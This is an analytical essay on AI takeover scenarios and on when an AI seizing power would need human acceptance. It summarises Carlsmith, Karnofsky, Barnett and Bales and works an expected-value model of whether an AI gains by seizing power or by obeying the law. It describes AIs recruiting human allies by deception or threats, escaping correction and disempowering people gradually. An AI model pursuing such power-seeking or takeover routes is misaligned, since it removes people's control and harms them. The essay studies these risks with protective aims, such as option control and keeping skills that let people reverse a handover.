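An AI that ruled Velland openly would need foreign governments to recognise it only while it had to buy their chips. How much an AI needed people's acceptance, and when, would depend on how it came to power. Writers on AI have described at least four ways this could happen. One AI far more capable than humanity could seize power suddenly. Many AIs of roughly human ability, already working throughout the economy, could seize it together. People could gradually hand over control because AI performed well and they trusted it. Or AIs could win legal rights and grow rich until they owned most of the world. The last two would count as takeovers only if people objected to the result and couldn't reverse it.

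| Scenario | Whose acceptance the AI needs | When | Could pay or fear replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure by one superior AI | Its developers, then any workers it can't replace | Before the seizure, then until it is self-sufficient | Not for developers; yes for workers, if it needs only a few |
| Seizure by many AIs of human ability | Employers, some human allies and one another | While their numbers grow, then until machines can do the work | Yes for allies; much harder for a whole society |
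| Control handed over through trust | Officials, voters and customers | Until people can no longer take control back | Hardly at first, but later yes |
| Lawful wealth and rights | Legislators, judges and the public | Until people no longer enforce the law | Pay could help, but threats would break the law |

A developer who runs an AI, or a company that hires one, only has to think it will do a job well, so much of this acceptance is not legitimacy.

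### Seizing power or keeping to the law

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for taking power with its best alternative. The comparison applies only to AIs that make and carry out plans and that care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. Such an AI would weigh its chance of success, how much it wanted the power, how much it disliked the steps needed to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it was with the alternative.

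Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then move abroad under a new identity. If she fails, the police may catch her. If she likes her job, she might well stay honest even though the money would be useful.

In a simplified version of this comparison, an AI would seize power if

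chance of success × value of control − cost of conflict > value of the lawful path.

The downsides of conflict for the AI include the fighting, anything it dislikes doing along the way, and the risk of what people would do to it if it lost.

Suppose that undisputed control of a working world is worth 100 to an AI and obeying the law is worth 30. The AI could lose a war, and it still needs human workers. If nobody accepts its rule, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, control is worth only 40 because many people stop working, and its expected loss from conflict is 10. Seizing power is then worth 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2, so the AI obeys the law. If people would accept its rule, fewer soldiers would fight it and more workers would stay at their jobs. Its chance of winning might rise to 50 per cent and the value of control to 100, while the expected loss from conflict fell to 5. Seizing power would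 then be worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, so the AI would do better to try.

An AI is more likely to seize power if people would accept it as a ruler, but less likely to if they accept it as a property owner, because obeying the law is then worth more to it. If people respected the AI's property and kept their contracts with it, obeying the law might be worth 60, and it would obey even if people were willing to be ruled by it.

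A large enough advantage makes these effects negligible. Suppose a self-sufficient AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and expects to lose only 1 unit of value in the conflict. Without acceptance it needs guards, which reduce the value of control from 100 to 98. Seizing power is then worth about 96 if nobody accepts its rule and 98 if everybody does. Legitimacy would change the AI's decision only if the lawful path were worth between 96 and 98.

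Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk tend to assume an advantage like this. An AI that can take over easily, and in many ways, can ignore what would happen if it failed and can probably find a way that doesn't violate its scruples. Even a trivial goal could then be enough to motivate a takeover. His earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) discusses Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has. The plan looks much worse if there is even a 1 per cent chance that people will shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip.

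An AI that thought it wrong to rule without people's consent might leave them in charge however strong it was. But an AI with many options might talk people into consenting. Its scruple would protect people only if it also covered how the AI got their consent.

### A sudden seizure by one superior AI

The introductory website AISafety.info describes how an AI that wanted control might behave as it grew stronger. A weak AI might simply obey people, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a much more powerful one might try to seize control. The site compares people facing that last AI to chimpanzees, who would lose a war against us even if they banded together and matched our numbers. By that analogy, the AI would not need people to believe it had a right to rule them, just as we have never needed chimpanzees to believe that about us.

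Before an AI can seize power, somebody has to build and run it. Developers who thought it dangerous could refuse, and an AI that has never run can't bribe or threaten them. But developers may run it because they wrongly think it's safe.

After seizing power, the AI would need people's cooperation only if machines couldn't yet do their work, and if it needed only a few thousand people, pay or threats might be enough. In Carlsmith's comparison, someone might be glad to receive a flourishing kingdom but not want one he could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that could defeat every army would face a similar problem if its victory left the chip plants it relied on without workers.

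Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligent AI would necessarily be so far ahead. Slightly weaker AIs would already be in use, some of them to guard against it, and other developers' systems might be close behind. The AI might then need help from these other AIs more than from any human.

### A seizure by many AIs of human ability

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. There would be more than 100 times as many copies as members of the American armed forces, and they would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He left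 aside why the AIs would want to overthrow humanity and assumed that they would work together.

He expected AIs to become numerous and powerful mainly through people's own choices, because using them is profitable. Companies would give them a role in major decisions, and armies might let them operate drones. Like rebels before a civil war, the AIs would mostly avoid isolated attacks until they had a real chance of winning. They would therefore need acceptance mainly from employers, well before any fighting, and a company can use AI to do its accounts without believing that AI should rule.

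The AIs would also want human allies. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit some people by deception or threats, and others by sincerely promising to treat them better once AIs were in charge. Someone who helps in return for such a promise has to believe that the AIs will win and keep their word, but doesn't have to think they deserve to win.

Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would work together is harder to accept. Carlsmith points out that even copies of one model might each want power for themselves, like clones of a psychopathic egoist. AIs with different goals would also have to share what they won. If ten groups divided control equally, each would get 10 of the 100 units even if victory were certain. If each group lost 3 units in the war, it would be left with 7, so a group that could get 8 by lawful trade would do better to stay out. A coalition would need shared goals, or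 terms that every group expected the others to keep.

Legitimacy would be most useful to an AI that took over before machines could replace human workers, because the AI would still need people to work and could not easily bribe or guard billions of them.

### Control that people hand over

In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen reposted part of a Reddit discussion on his blog under the title *Should OneQuadrillionOwls be worried?* The Reddit writer imagines an AI that does not hate humanity and gains power by being effective and winning trust. Some people come to fear how much it controls and end up at odds with a government that is part human and part AI. The writer expects chaos to follow and blames "the fickleness of the human notion of legitimacy", because people may reject an AI for what it is, however well it governs.

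It seems unfair to call many of these objectors fickle. Someone can trust an AI to run the hospitals and, without contradiction, deny that it has any right to decide who pays for them. If Levi is right that trust can produce obedience without legitimacy, an AI with a good record might govern for years even if few people thought it had a right to. It could lose that obedience as soon as its record worsened, much as Weber's Chinese emperor could lose his authority after a flood.

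Early on, this AI would depend on acceptance more than an AI in any of the other scenarios. Officials could stop using it at any time. It would have no police to intimidate them with, and if anyone caught it bribing them, it would lose the trust that had given it influence.

An AI's position would improve as people forgot how to manage without it. Suppose the government of Velland, an imaginary island, gives an AI the tax records, then the hospitals, then command of the police. Fifteen years later, the islanders elect a party that promises to take them all back. The new government can start with the tax office if enough retired clerks still know how to run it. If nobody does, the government may have to leave the AI in charge even though most voters no longer accept it. The AI will then have taken over, and since it commands the police, it could use fear in place of trust. Kulveit and colleagues'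 account of gradual disempowerment is similar, though it doesn't require any AI to want power.

### Lawful wealth and rights

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, even if their goals differ from ours. He thinks an AI about as capable as a person would usually do better to trade for what it wanted than to steal it, and he expects most AIs to trade. In a 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he compared AIs to genetically engineered people, who might be cleverer than the rest of us without wanting to overthrow the government. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

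Barnett's AIs would need legislators and judges to recognise their rights, and he concedes that the public would probably dislike the idea at first. The AIs could make it more attractive by offering valuable work, but they couldn't lawfully threaten people into agreeing. The scenario doesn't require anyone to think that the AIs have a right to rule.

At present the law offers such an AI almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein point out that threatening it with punishment would hardly deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore relies on many small trades instead.

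Barnett argues, in a comment on Carlsmith's framework, that an AI might obey the law even if it could easily win a war, because wars are wasteful, other AIs may join the defence, and a failed attempt could get the AI shut down. He adds that as AIs grow stronger, takeover becomes easier but can also become less worthwhile compared with compromise. The overwhelmingly strong AI in the earlier example could get about 96 units by force, so if it already owned 97 lawfully, it would do slightly better to leave people the other three.

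In reply to Barnett's proposal, Steven Byrnes argued that wherever people draw the line between legal and illegal, some AIs will look for profitable ways to cross it. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it can own property, and even more if it can also commit profitable crimes. Barnett answered that people with very different values usually live together in peace, and that wars result from failures to bargain rather than from different values alone. Byrnes thought people would have to concede more and more as they had less to offer and war became less risky for AIs, until the AIs offered them only a painless death in return for not resisting.

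Barnett argues that in the near future, people's control of the physical world would let them punish an AI that attacked them. He expects people to be easier to eliminate later, but he also expects AIs to have less reason to do it, just as few of us have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers. The comparison is not very comforting, since farmers and settlers took most hunter-gatherers' land because they wanted to use it, even where the owners were too weak to obstruct them. Barnett does consider whether AIs might harm people incidentally, as builders harm wild animals. He thinks people would be safer than animals because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up.

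Byrnes's deeper objection is that people obey rules because almost everyone wants to fit in, and because most people will punish or shame the few who break them, even when doing so is against their own interests. If agents followed rules only when it benefited them, somebody would have to watch the police and judges too. Guive Assadi's argument that property is a focal point partly answers this, but the answer is weak for people who couldn't hurt an AI.

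In comments on Carlsmith's framework, other critics questioned the value of the lawful path, and one thought an AI would see almost none in it because the AI's goals would hardly overlap with ours. That is plausible for an AI whose owner is about to retrain it, but less so for one that can buy what it wants.

Another critic objected that AIs could act lawfully and peacefully and still do things to people that those people hadn't chosen. AIs might legally lobby for factories whose heat boiled the oceans, or spread an ideology that made people willing to starve for the sake of the robot economy. Barnett said he would count boiling the oceans as violent and unlawful. His later post *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people lose much of their wealth and influence, but AIs don't make the planet too hot to live on. The ideology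 example is harder to set aside, because its believers would fully accept the AIs' rule and starve as a result.

An AI that began by acting lawfully could also seize power later. It might obey the law while it was weak and use its earnings to buy the chips, factories and robots that would make a takeover sure to succeed. It would need people's acceptance to get started, but might no longer need it by the time it reconsidered obeying the law.

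### Whether AI power must come at people's expense

Barnett expects people to live well even as AIs gain most of the power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales examines whether people must lose power when AIs gain it. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains the power to do more, and so do the patients she cures. Anyone who gains illegitimate power over other people disempowers them. AIs have an obvious reason to want the power to do things, since money and energy are useful for almost any goal, but people would not necessarily lose power if AIs gained it in this sense.

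Bales describes three ways humans might lose: domination, in which AIs control what people do; incapacitation, in which AIs take away what people need for a decent life; and disenfranchisement, in which AIs end humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. One can happen without the others. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could live well on Earth but would have no say in most of what happened.

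Legitimacy would be most useful to AIs that wanted to control people. Bales suggests they would have reason to do so only in a "Goldilocks zone", where they could overpower people but still had something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Even then, trade might get them more than force. An AI too powerful for this zone might leave people alone. If its goals had no natural limit, it might instead take the land and energy people depended on. It could starve them without giving them an order, so it would not matter whether they thought it had a right to command them.

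Bales concludes that AIs would probably disempower people radically if they were vastly more capable than us and had unlimited goals, but that the case is much weaker otherwise. In 2024 he thought the arguments for both assumptions were speculative. AI has since become far more capable, which makes the assumption about ability easier to believe, but it is still unclear what such AIs would want.

### Whether superiority or self-sufficiency comes first

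An AI would pass through Bales's zone as a ruler that needs workers only if it became able to overpower people before it could do without them. The order matters because superiority and self-sufficiency affect different parts of the AI's decision. Superiority raises its chance of winning a conflict and reduces what it would lose in one. Self-sufficiency means that control is still valuable to it if people refuse to work. The table applies the numbers from the earlier examples to each combination of the two.

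| The AI's position | Value of seizing power if nobody accepts its rule | Value if people accept it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could lose, needs workers | 2 | 45 | 43 |
| Could lose, self-sufficient | 19 | 45 | 26 |
| Almost sure to win, needs workers | 39 | 98 | 59 |
| Almost sure to win, self-sufficient | 96 | 98 | 2 |

Acceptance is worth most to an AI that is almost sure to win but still needs workers. Such an AI could defeat any army but have nobody to run the power stations. Pay and fear might keep many people at work. If they kept enough people working to make control worth 80, seizing power without acceptance would be worth about 78, and acceptance would add only 20.

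If superiority comes first, people will keep some leverage until machines can replace them, which might take a couple of years if Cotra is right or decades if Lee is. If self-sufficiency comes first, they will have no such period. Companies would automate the mines, chip plants and power stations for profit while governments could still defeat any AI. People might feel safe, but an AI that later became strong enough to win would already have everything it needed to operate without them.

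The figures also apply only to an AI that wants people to work for it or keep out of its way, not to one that wants people gone or wants to rule by consent.

### When withholding trust would protect people

People can prevent a sudden seizure of power by refusing to run a dangerous AI or to build the machines that would let it do without people. Disapproval after the seizure would help only if the AI still needed people's work and they could hold out against its threats.

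Withholding trust is harder when millions of AIs are spread throughout the economy. A cautious company that refuses to use them may lose business to its competitors, so governments would have to set common limits, for example on which weapons AIs may operate. Carlsmith calls restrictions like these "option control", and shaping an AI's goals "motivation control". He recommends combining them, much as societies discourage crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

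People can take back power that an AI gained through trust as long as they can still use it themselves. Velland's islanders would be safer if they kept some clerks in practice and voted every few years on whether to renew the AI's contract. Complaining about the AI would not protect the islanders if they let the last clerks retire.

Withholding trust could backfire if an AI is choosing between obeying the law and seizing power by force. Suppose it no longer needs workers but could lose a war, so seizing power without acceptance is worth 19 to it. It will obey the law if doing so is worth 30. If people refuse to recognise its property and the value of obeying falls to 10, it will do better to fight. Their refusal would protect them only if it also kept the AI too weak to have much chance of winning. Recognising its property would give it a reason to keep the peace, but it might spend its earnings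 on becoming strong enough to break that peace.
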